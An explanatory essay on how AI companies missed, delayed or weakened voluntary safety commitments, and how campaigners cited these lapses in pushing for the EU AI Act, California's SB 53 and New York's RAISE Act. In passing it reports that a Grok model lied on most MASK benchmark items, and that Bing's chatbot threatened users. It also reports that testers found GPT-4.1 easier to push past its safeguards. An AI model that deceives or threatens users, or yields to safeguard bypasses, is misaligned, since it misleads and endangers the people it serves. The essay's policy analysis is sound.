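# AI Safety Lapses as Evidence in the Campaigns for Binding Transparency Laws

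## The voluntary promises and the three laws

From 2023 on, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, report the results, and publish the rules they use to decide whether a model is fit to release. No law required them to make or keep these promises. Companies kept some of them late, weakened some and left others undone. In 2024 and 2025 the European Union, California and New York adopted laws that turn parts of these promises into legal duties. People who campaigned for such laws cited the lapses as a reason to pass them.

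A lapse here means a promise that a company missed, kept late or weakened. People often dispute whether a lapse amounts to a breach. A lapse may also have no effect on a law, because it may never come up in the legislature, or campaigners may raise it at every hearing without changing the bill.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to a common set of promises. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and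 Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The full text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight promises. The companies would have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and a model's capacity to copy itself. They would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They would also share information about risks with one another and with governments, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, reward outsiders who find flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images. The last two promises, on research into societal risks and on using AI for society's greatest challenges,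 are so general that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

The scope clause makes it hard to hold a company to the reporting promise. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier. On a natural reading, a company that released a strong model, but not the strongest in the world, owed no report. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Neither version specified whether the report was due before release, at release or some weeks later. A company that released a model without a report could therefore argue that it owed none, or did not owe it yet.

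As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the administration attached no penalty to the commitments and set up no mechanism to monitor them. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had made public by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 52% in the version published in conference proceedings. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

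A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept the promise, not necessarily that the company had broken it. Except on public reporting, the companies did not promise to publish proof. A company may run an excellent programme against insider theft and have sound reasons to keep quiet about it.

The administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, that the commitments might become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it, and that their force without new legislation was unclear. They also noted that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect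 decisions to release a model.

### The Seoul commitments

The next round of promises came closer to that decision. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine were already on the White House list (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The others were xAI, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai followed in February 2025, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported.

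This time the main promise had a deadline. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, commits signatories to define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, to explain how they will stay below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot. The companies also promised to be open about how they do this, except where it would reveal sensitive commercial information. They kept the right to change their approach if they published the change and their reasons.

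The Seoul commitments again carried no penalty. For its article *AI Seoul Summit*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry on the day of the announcement whether voluntary promises were enough. It cited a Politico report that three of four developers had yet to provide the pre-release access to models that they had agreed to at the Bletchley summit six months before. The ministry answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the UK government release but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

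*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025. All twelve were among the twenty companies that signed at Seoul or joined later, so eight signatories still had no framework ten months after the deadline. The count depends on what qualifies as a framework. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices, but treats neither as the promised framework.

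### What a framework and a model card contain

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability in advance, sets a threshold for it, tests its models, and promises stronger protections if a model reaches that threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is reached when a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have reduced the risk far enough, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still being developed.

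In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that all twelve documents describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The update procedure matters most for disputes about lapses, since a company that loosens its framework can correctly say that the framework always allowed for revision. Critics can reply that a promise means little if the company may rewrite it when it starts to limit what the company can do.

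In a model card, or system card, the developer describes what a single model can do, where it fails, which safety tests it went through and with what results, and which safeguards are in place. The framework sets out what the company intends to do with every model, and outsiders need the card to check whether the company did so with a particular one.

### The three laws

The three laws are called transparency laws because they require developers to disclose their safety practices and incidents without setting a technical standard they must meet. This description fits the two American statutes better than the European one.

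State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his more demanding SB 1047 in September 2024. Wiener introduced the new bill on 7 January 2025 and Newsom signed it on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models whose training uses more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, though smaller developers can include much less in theirs. A model card with the required information counts as a report. Developers must also tell the state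 about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The final text was then set by a chapter amendment, which New York uses to make changes agreed between the governor and legislature to a newly signed law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. Developers must disclose their safety protocols, as in California, but have only 72 hours to report an incident.

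The European Union's AI Act is older and broader. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and the general-purpose rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that took at least 10^23 operations to train must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, or if the European AI Office singles out a smaller model, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. CSIS describes these duties as broadly worded. The details are in the Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show that they comply.

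| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join; the first safety framework appears |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments |
| June 2024 | European Union adopts the AI Act |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
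| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris summit, the deadline for Seoul frameworks |
| June 2025 | New York legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| July 2025 | Final Code of Practice appears |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect |

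### How to tell whether a lapse shaped a law

Legislators seldom record why they chose one clause over another, so influence has to be inferred from citation, timing, fit and direction.

Citation is the most direct link between a lapse and a law. It occurs when an official document, such as a statute's findings, a committee analysis or a governor's message, names the lapse as a reason for the law. A campaigner's letter does not count, because it shows only that someone made the argument. The findings of SB 53 are a borderline case. In them, the California legislature declared that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". This criticizes developers' record but identifies no company or episode, and it would be just as true of a developer that had never promised anything.

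Timing can rule out influence more easily than it can establish it. If a clause was already in the bill when a lapse became known, the clause was not a response to it. The text of the European Act was final by June 2024, so nothing a company did in 2025 can have shaped it, though the Code of Practice was still open. The case of SB 53 is less clear because the bill went through seven rounds of amendment between February and September 2025, according to LegiScan, and legislators could have responded to the news in any of them.

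A lapse fits a law if the law's duty would have covered it, had the duty been in force. Fit depends on the company and the model as well as the conduct. For example, California's law would not require a framework from a Seoul signatory that missed the Paris deadline but never trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Direction concerns how the duty changed afterwards. If lapses influenced legislators, the clauses that address them should have become stricter, or at least survived the negotiations. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for one of the bill's last hearings, begins its list of concessions to opponents with the removal of independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Outside audits are about the most natural remedy for a company that does not follow its own framework, so their removal is evidence against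 a strong influence. This evidence is not decisive, because a lapse might have saved another clause that opponents would otherwise have removed.

Fit is the easiest of the four to find and to overrate. These laws largely turn what companies already promised or did into legal duties. A law copied from promises will fit any breach of them, even if its drafters had never heard of one. SB 53, for instance, requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that quietly weakened its policy would violate that rule. But the Seoul signatories had already promised to publish such changes with their reasons, so a drafter could have written the clause just by adding a deadline to that promise.

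Other influences may deserve the credit. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published a report on frontier AI policy in June 2025. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that SB 53 sought to carry out the report's recommendations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) likewise describes the statute as codifying parts of the report. CSIS attributes the likeness between the American and European rules to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on all of them at once. Bengio backed SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California report, served as vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups, and helped score the sixteen companies on their White House promises. People like him could plausibly have brought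 the record of lapses into the drafting, along with everything else they knew about the industry.

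## The lapses that campaigners could cite, and the companies' answers

A company breaks a promise when it acts against the wording while that wording is in force. It keeps a promise late when it delivers what it owes after the deadline, or after outsiders needed it. It rewrites a promise when it changes the wording first and then acts within the new version. Legislators need a different clause for each. A duty to follow one's own published rules deals with broken promises, and a fixed date for publication deals with late ones. To stop a company from loosening its rules before it acts, legislators would also have to restrict changes to those rules.

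Many complaints fit none of these descriptions because the promise was loose enough that a company could keep it while doing very little. Most complaints about the first year of the White House commitments are of this kind.

### Promises that were easy to keep

Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, rated the companies for the website AI Lab Watch. He said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments that year, but that much of what they did to meet them was weak.

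His main example was bug bounties, the payments that companies offer to outsiders who find flaws. Under the fourth White House promise, a company could set up bounties or prizes for reports of weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or it could "include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". OpenAI's programme excluded problems with the models themselves. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Stein-Perlman counted OpenAI's exclusion as a failure, but he also told Transformer that a bounty "that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". The wording supports him, because only the first option mentions unsafe behaviour. A company that chose the second could keep its promise by paying only for flaws in, for example, its chatbot's login page.

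Another promise left the companies less room for interpretation. They undertook to give "significant attention" in their testing to a list of dangers, including a model's capacity to copy itself. According to Stein-Perlman, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company does not test for self-replication specifically, but does test whether its models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, an ability that might come first. The answer has some merit, since a model that cannot break into a computer will have trouble installing itself there. But Meta also admitted by it that it ran no specific test for a danger that the commitments name. Of all the first-year complaints, this one comes closest to identifying a breach, though Meta could argue that the scope clause exempts it because it had released no model beyond the industry frontier.

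The most quotable story that year was the Washington Post's report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o through internal testing in a single week. A whistleblower told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. A company spokesperson answered that its safety practices were still "really rigorous" and disputed that such descriptions were fair. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a minimum testing time, so neither report shows a breach, and a short test may still be a good one. But Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC told Transformer that outsiders do not know exactly what the companies test for or what they find.

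No one Transformer quoted tied these complaints to a particular bill. Chris Painter of METR came closest, saying the field would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" release

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best documented of the 2025 episodes, largely because PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, took it up. The dates below come from PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and, for the last two rows, from Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025).

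| Date in 2025 | What Google did or said |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, free to anyone, with no information on safety testing |
| 3 April | Tells TechCrunch that it has published no model card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | Says that it tested the model before release, but does not answer whether the British government's AI Security Institute took part |
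| 16 April | Releases a "Preview" version, essentially the same model, with a model card that mentions no outside testing |
| 28 April | Adds "third party external testers" to the card without naming them |
| Late June | Publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | Says that the institute and other outside testers did check Gemini 2.5 |

Google had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. The White House promise to report on new models applied to "public releases" of models stronger than anything else on the market, and it made no exception for experimental ones. Anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the first day, and Nolan reports that Google claimed it beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Google therefore owed a report, since it cannot easily maintain that a model it advertised in those terms falls below the frontier.

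Google published the report 22 days after releasing the model. The White House text sets no deadline, so Google can say it kept its promise, and that is hard to refute from the wording alone. Google kept the promise late rather than breaking it, but the delay undercut its purpose. The report was supposed to include the tests a company ran to decide whether the model was fit for release, and the public had the model for three weeks without them. One AI governance expert called the report, a six-page model card, "meager" and "worrisome".

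The Seoul commitments gave critics two more arguments. In AGORA's copy, Paragraph I obliges signatories to assess a model's risks before they deploy it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model went through "pre-release testing", and nobody has shown otherwise. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this paragraph, and that claim seems about right.

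PauseAI's charge under paragraph VIII is more serious. In that paragraph, the signatories promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models. PauseAI calls Google's silence an explicit violation. Paragraph VII lets a company withhold sensitive commercial information, but paragraph VIII has no such exception, and the phrase "third party external testers" explains very little. In Google's defence, paragraph VIII sets no date and does not clearly require a new explanation for every model, so a company might argue that a general account in its safety framework is enough. I think Google probably breached the commitment if the explanation had to accompany the model. Otherwise, the question remains open.

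On 29 August 2025 a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians, since grown to 63, put the charge to Google's AI chief in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories included a former defence secretary, Lord Browne of Ladyton, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They rejected the "experimental" defence, arguing that a model which anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". They asked Google to adopt that definition of deployment, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which governments and outside bodies test each model, and when. They were slightly imprecise in saying that the model card arrived "a month" after the release.

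Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". This answered the question it had left open in April, but it did not mention when the British institute got access. Google told Time magazine that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's work could not have affected the decision to release. Even this does not breach paragraph I, which mentions evaluation by a company's "home government". The signatories defined that as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, which for Google is the United States.

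The parliamentarians asked Google to act but named no bill. PauseAI was more open about the wider aim, saying it wanted to hold Google to account partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". By the date of the letter, the European Code of Practice was final, but SB 53 and the terms of New York's law could still change. Senator Wiener's office was friendlier towards the companies when it promoted SB 53. It listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as having made voluntary commitments, credited several Californian developers with "industry-leading safety practices", and presented the bill as a way to codify the commitments and level the playing field.

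Meta's model card for Llama 4 drew similar criticism that year. Nolan describes it as about as brief and limited in detail as Google's. This complaint concerns the card's contents. The White House text lists what a report should contain but lets the company decide how much detail to include.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report for it. According to Nolan, the company's reason was that GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, do better on many benchmarks.

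Google had argued that a release was exempt because of its label. OpenAI's defence, which relied on the scope of the promise, is much better. GPT-4.1 fell outside the White House scope clause if OpenAI's own reasoning models were stronger overall. The Seoul definition is a little wider because it includes models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", without requiring that they do so overall. Someone could therefore argue that it covers a model that equals the best at a few important tasks, but that reading is a stretch. On the more natural reading, OpenAI broke no promise.

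OpenAI did depart from its own practice, since it had published safety reports for its earlier fine-tuned models, as CyberScoop pointed out. SplxAI, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, then ran its own trials and found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and permit deliberate misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in such findings, and a model that is easier to misuse is not necessarily capable of severe harm. Still, the result exposes a weakness in the frontier test. A rule based only on capability will miss a model that is less capable than the best but also less safe than the one it replaces.

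California's SB 53 bases its duty on a fixed computing threshold, so the developer of a new model above that threshold could not excuse itself by pointing to a better model of its own. Nolan presents GPT-4.1 and the Google case as part of a wider retreat from disclosure, but does not connect GPT-4.1 with any bill.

### xAI's missed deadlines and its own threshold

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, never signed the White House commitments. It did sign at Seoul, and so it owed a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Under paragraph II of the Seoul text, the framework had to contain risk thresholds and an explanation of how the company chose them.

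xAI published a draft that month. In the version dated 20 February, xAI (2025) wrote that it intended to choose its benchmarks and set its thresholds for malicious use "in a future version". Next to a test of practical laboratory knowledge about viruses, the draft gives the threshold as "X%", with 15% as an example. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test, and the best models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. The example suggests that xAI meant its safeguards to hold Grok, its model, well below expert level. But an example does not bind anyone, and a framework with blanks where the thresholds should be is not what xAI had promised. Of the 2025 episodes this is the plainest failure to meet a written deadline.

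xAI then missed its own 10 May deadline for publishing a final framework, according to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, as reported by Çelebi (2025) in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The fuller version is dated 20 August, 102 days after that deadline and more than six months after the Paris summit.

Between the two versions, in July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called this reckless. The release attracted more notice than the missing thresholds had, but it less clearly broke the wording of the Seoul commitments. At Seoul the companies affirmed a general commitment to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. They did not promise a report for each model on the day of its release, and xAI had made no promise to the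 White House that would have required one.

xAI's August framework finally gave outsiders numbers by which to judge the company, and they did so within days. Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, describes xAI's commitment not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company answered that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models do.

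If the rule reads as Gallagher describes it, this is the best candidate for a broken promise in the period. The company published a threshold it had chosen itself, and a week later released a model that did not meet it. A threshold rules out very little if the developer can decide after the test which models it covers. Yet xAI left itself some room in the document's opening lines, which refer to thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it can be compared with the threshold only if it is the share of lies.

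The Midas Project was citing xAI's record well before the August framework. In February 2025 it announced that most of the sixteen original Seoul signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral AI, had failed "to live up to every component of the promise as described". This is a strict standard, since a company that missed a single component would fail it. The announcement, preserved in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), includes Jimmy Pham's appeal to governments and civil society to stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they do not keep. In 2026, Gallagher used the xAI episodes to argue for going beyond the three laws.

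### OpenAI's rewritten framework

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that under the old version, the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. The new version allows the release of "High" models with adequate safeguards. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new levels describe what a model can do before them.

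Another new clause, with no counterpart in the older logic, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly disclose that it was making an adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is reasonable, since one company's restraint protects the public less once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere. But OpenAI's promise now depends partly on the conduct of its least careful competitor, and a critic can no longer tell from the framework alone what OpenAI will refuse to do.

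OpenAI's revision did not in itself breach the Seoul commitments, because the signatories had kept the right to revise their approaches openly and OpenAI published the revision. But using the clause could breach paragraph IV, in which signatories promise to hold back a model that is too risky, with no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI would break that promise if it used the clause to release a model above its threshold, unless it had first raised the threshold, which the right to revise appears to allow. The Seoul text therefore offers weak protection against the clause's use.

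Experts disagreed about the new version, several of them on social media, according to Fortune. Some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily and welcomed its clearer risk categories and closer attention to models that might replicate themselves or evade safeguards. Others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were worried. The dispute was not between supporters and opponents of a bill.

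The episode is awkward evidence for supporters of a transparency law. It shows a developer loosening its rules under competitive pressure, or at least preparing to, which is a reason to want rules that the developer cannot change alone. But SB 53 only requires a company to publish a changed framework with a justification, and OpenAI had already published this one voluntarily.

OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, which became public in 2024, restrained departing employees from criticising the company. They were not a lapse in the sense used here, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text contains a promise about staff contracts. They still matter because outsiders often learn of a rushed test or an ignored rule from people who worked at the company, as they did with GPT-4o. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025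 version of SB 53 would have barred large developers from using contracts that stop employees from reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. That clause overlaps only partly with OpenAI's terms, since it would not protect a former employee who went to the press.

### What the scores can and cannot show

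Journalists and campaigners picked these episodes, naturally favoring famous companies and conspicuous failures. The 52% average from Wang and colleagues is a check on that selection, because they scored all sixteen White House signatories with the same rubric.

The researchers took each of the rubric's 30 indicators from the text of the companies' commitments, with two to seven for each promise. The seventh promise, for example, has four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. The researchers then defined what would count as a yes. For the first of these four, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

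Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator yes or no, citing a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and all four settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. The two scorers' disagreement also supports Stein-Perlman's complaint, since both worked from the same documents.

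The study's main limitation is that it relies on what the companies publish, which can make a score too high as well as too low. The researchers excluded leaks and press reports, so OpenAI could not lose a point over the story about GPT-4o's week of testing. They also gave credit for a constructive step even where a company's other conduct undermined it. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

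The sixteen companies averaged 92% on marking AI-made audio and images, but eight of them had no models that produce either and received full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All sixteen reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the commitments, which fits the earlier complaint about Meta and Microsoft. The companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero.

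The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for model weights, but the body gives 22.9%. The individual scores fit the lower figure better. Eleven companies scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. If Amazon and Google met one each, the average is just under 17%. Only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats.

The scores also fit poorly with a simple account of reckless frontier developers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading-edge companies, took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. According to the researchers, several of the low scorers largely do not develop their own models, and some of the promises suited them badly. A law aimed at the largest developers would do little about those scores. xAI, which had perhaps the worst record of 2025, was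 not scored because it never signed.

Public reporting is the only promise for which a missing document is itself evidence of a lapse. Even OpenAI failed two of the seven indicators for public reporting, those on a model's limitations and its appropriate uses.

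## The supporters' case: broken promises and promises worth enforcing

Supporters of a binding law in California gave two reasons for turning the companies' promises into legal duties: companies had broken their promises and would continue to do so, and companies were already keeping them, so a law would add little burden. These reasons seem to conflict, because a law is hardly needed if companies already do everything it requires, and it would add more than a little burden if they don't. Yet the same people used both reasons, and in August 2024 two of them put both in one letter.

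### The argument from failure

Set out step by step, the argument from broken promises runs as follows:

1. Developers publicly promised to take certain safety measures.
2. Some of them did not take the measures, or took them too late.
3. They paid no price that would make them keep the next promise.
4. A legal duty with a penalty would make them keep it.

Lapses are evidence that companies broke their promises, but not that fines would have changed anything. The claim that companies faced no consequences also needs qualifying. Nobody fined Google or xAI, but public pressure may have had some effect on both. Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after three weeks of criticism, and xAI finished its safety framework six months late. Supporters of the law can accept this and still argue that three weeks is too long to wait for a model card when the public already has the model.

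William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, made the most detailed version of the argument in support of SB 1047, the bill that Newsom later vetoed. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, wrote to the governor and the leaders of both houses on 22 August, when the final vote was about a week away, according to Fortune (2024). They said they had left because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems "safely, honestly, and responsibly", and they gave particulars:

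- OpenAI had made departing staff sign away the right to criticise it, on pain of losing vested shares worth millions.
- GPT-4 had gone into use in India in violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures, although the company described its releases as "cautious" and "gradual".
- OpenAI had supplied the technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten users.
- OpenAI had claimed "strict internal security controls" despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising concerns about security.
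- Prominent safety researchers had left, one of them complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Hardly any of this is strictly a broken voluntary commitment. The India release shows this best. Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress who wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, date it to 2022 and say that OpenAI's safety board had not yet approved the model. That was before the White House commitments, and the procedures in question were internal. The words "cautious" and "gradual" come from Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023, to which the two former employees linked. If the former employees are right, OpenAI gave the Senate a flattering account of its past conduct rather than breaking a promise.

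A duty to keep published promises would not have covered a breach of unpublished procedures, but a ban on misleading statements might have. SB 53 now contains such a ban, although a word like "cautious" would probably be too vague to support a case.

The India episode went from the least substantiated claim in June to one of the firmer ones by the time of the August letter. When Kokotajlo and other current and former employees first went public, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that his only specific complaint was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, and that Microsoft denied it. The criticism was fair then, but Microsoft later withdrew its denial, as Warren and Trahan note.

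Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that none of these incidents had caused catastrophic harm, but they attributed this to lucky timing, since "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built". SB 1047, the bill they supported, would have imposed its main penalties only if a model caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. By their own account, then, most of the conduct they listed would have cost OpenAI nothing. SB 53 suits their argument better because it lets the state fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, even if nobody is hurt.

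They also argued that safety failures can help make the case for a law only if outsiders learn of them, a point that supporters of both bills relied on but seldom spelled out. If a developer is doing something seriously unsafe, they wrote, its employees "will be the first to know". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Scoop*, ran into the same difficulty. He had spoken to three people who left OpenAI after November 2023 and summed up their accounts as "promises have been made and not kept", but almost everything they told him was off the record until Saunders agreed to be named. Accounts that nobody can check are poor evidence of a lapse, but they are better evidence of the need to protect employees who speak openly, which both bills set out to do.

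### Distrust without a list of lapses

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, made the argument more generally. In his office's release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he credited the large developers with "admirable commitments" but said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". He named no company and no broken promise. In the same release, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, a sponsor of the vetoed bill, said that most voters do not trust companies to put safety first on their own, which is a claim about public opinion, not the companies' record.

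Wiener was blunter in the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. He called AI "an industry that we should not trust to regulate itself or make voluntary commitments". But he added that he was "not casting aspersions on anyone", and explained his distrust by saying "This is capitalism".

Wiener bases his version of the case on incentives rather than the record of lapses. He argues that companies competing for customers and investors will be tempted to cut corners, so legislators should not wait to see whether they do. This is harder to dispute in debate, because Google can argue at length about whether its model card was late but cannot easily deny that it wants to release models before its rivals. But the same reasoning applies to almost any industry, so it does little to establish which duties AI developers in particular should have.

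The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection has quoted a similar claim from current and former employees of AI companies. In a June 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", they wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Because this is insiders' testimony about motive, it does not depend on proof that a particular company broke a particular promise.

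The history of the bills also suggests that distrust came before the lapses. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast episode recorded after SB 53 became law, Wiener says that people at AI companies and start-ups invited him to a series of dinners, where some worried that the public was relying on "non-binding pledges". He published an outline at the end of the 2023 legislative session, about six months before SB 1047, and he says the final bill largely followed it. The White House commitments were then only a few months old, and the Seoul commitments did not exist. The best-known lapses of 2024 and 2025 therefore cannot have given Wiener the idea of legislating, and at most gave him and his allies better arguments for it.

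### What opposition to a law shows about a promise

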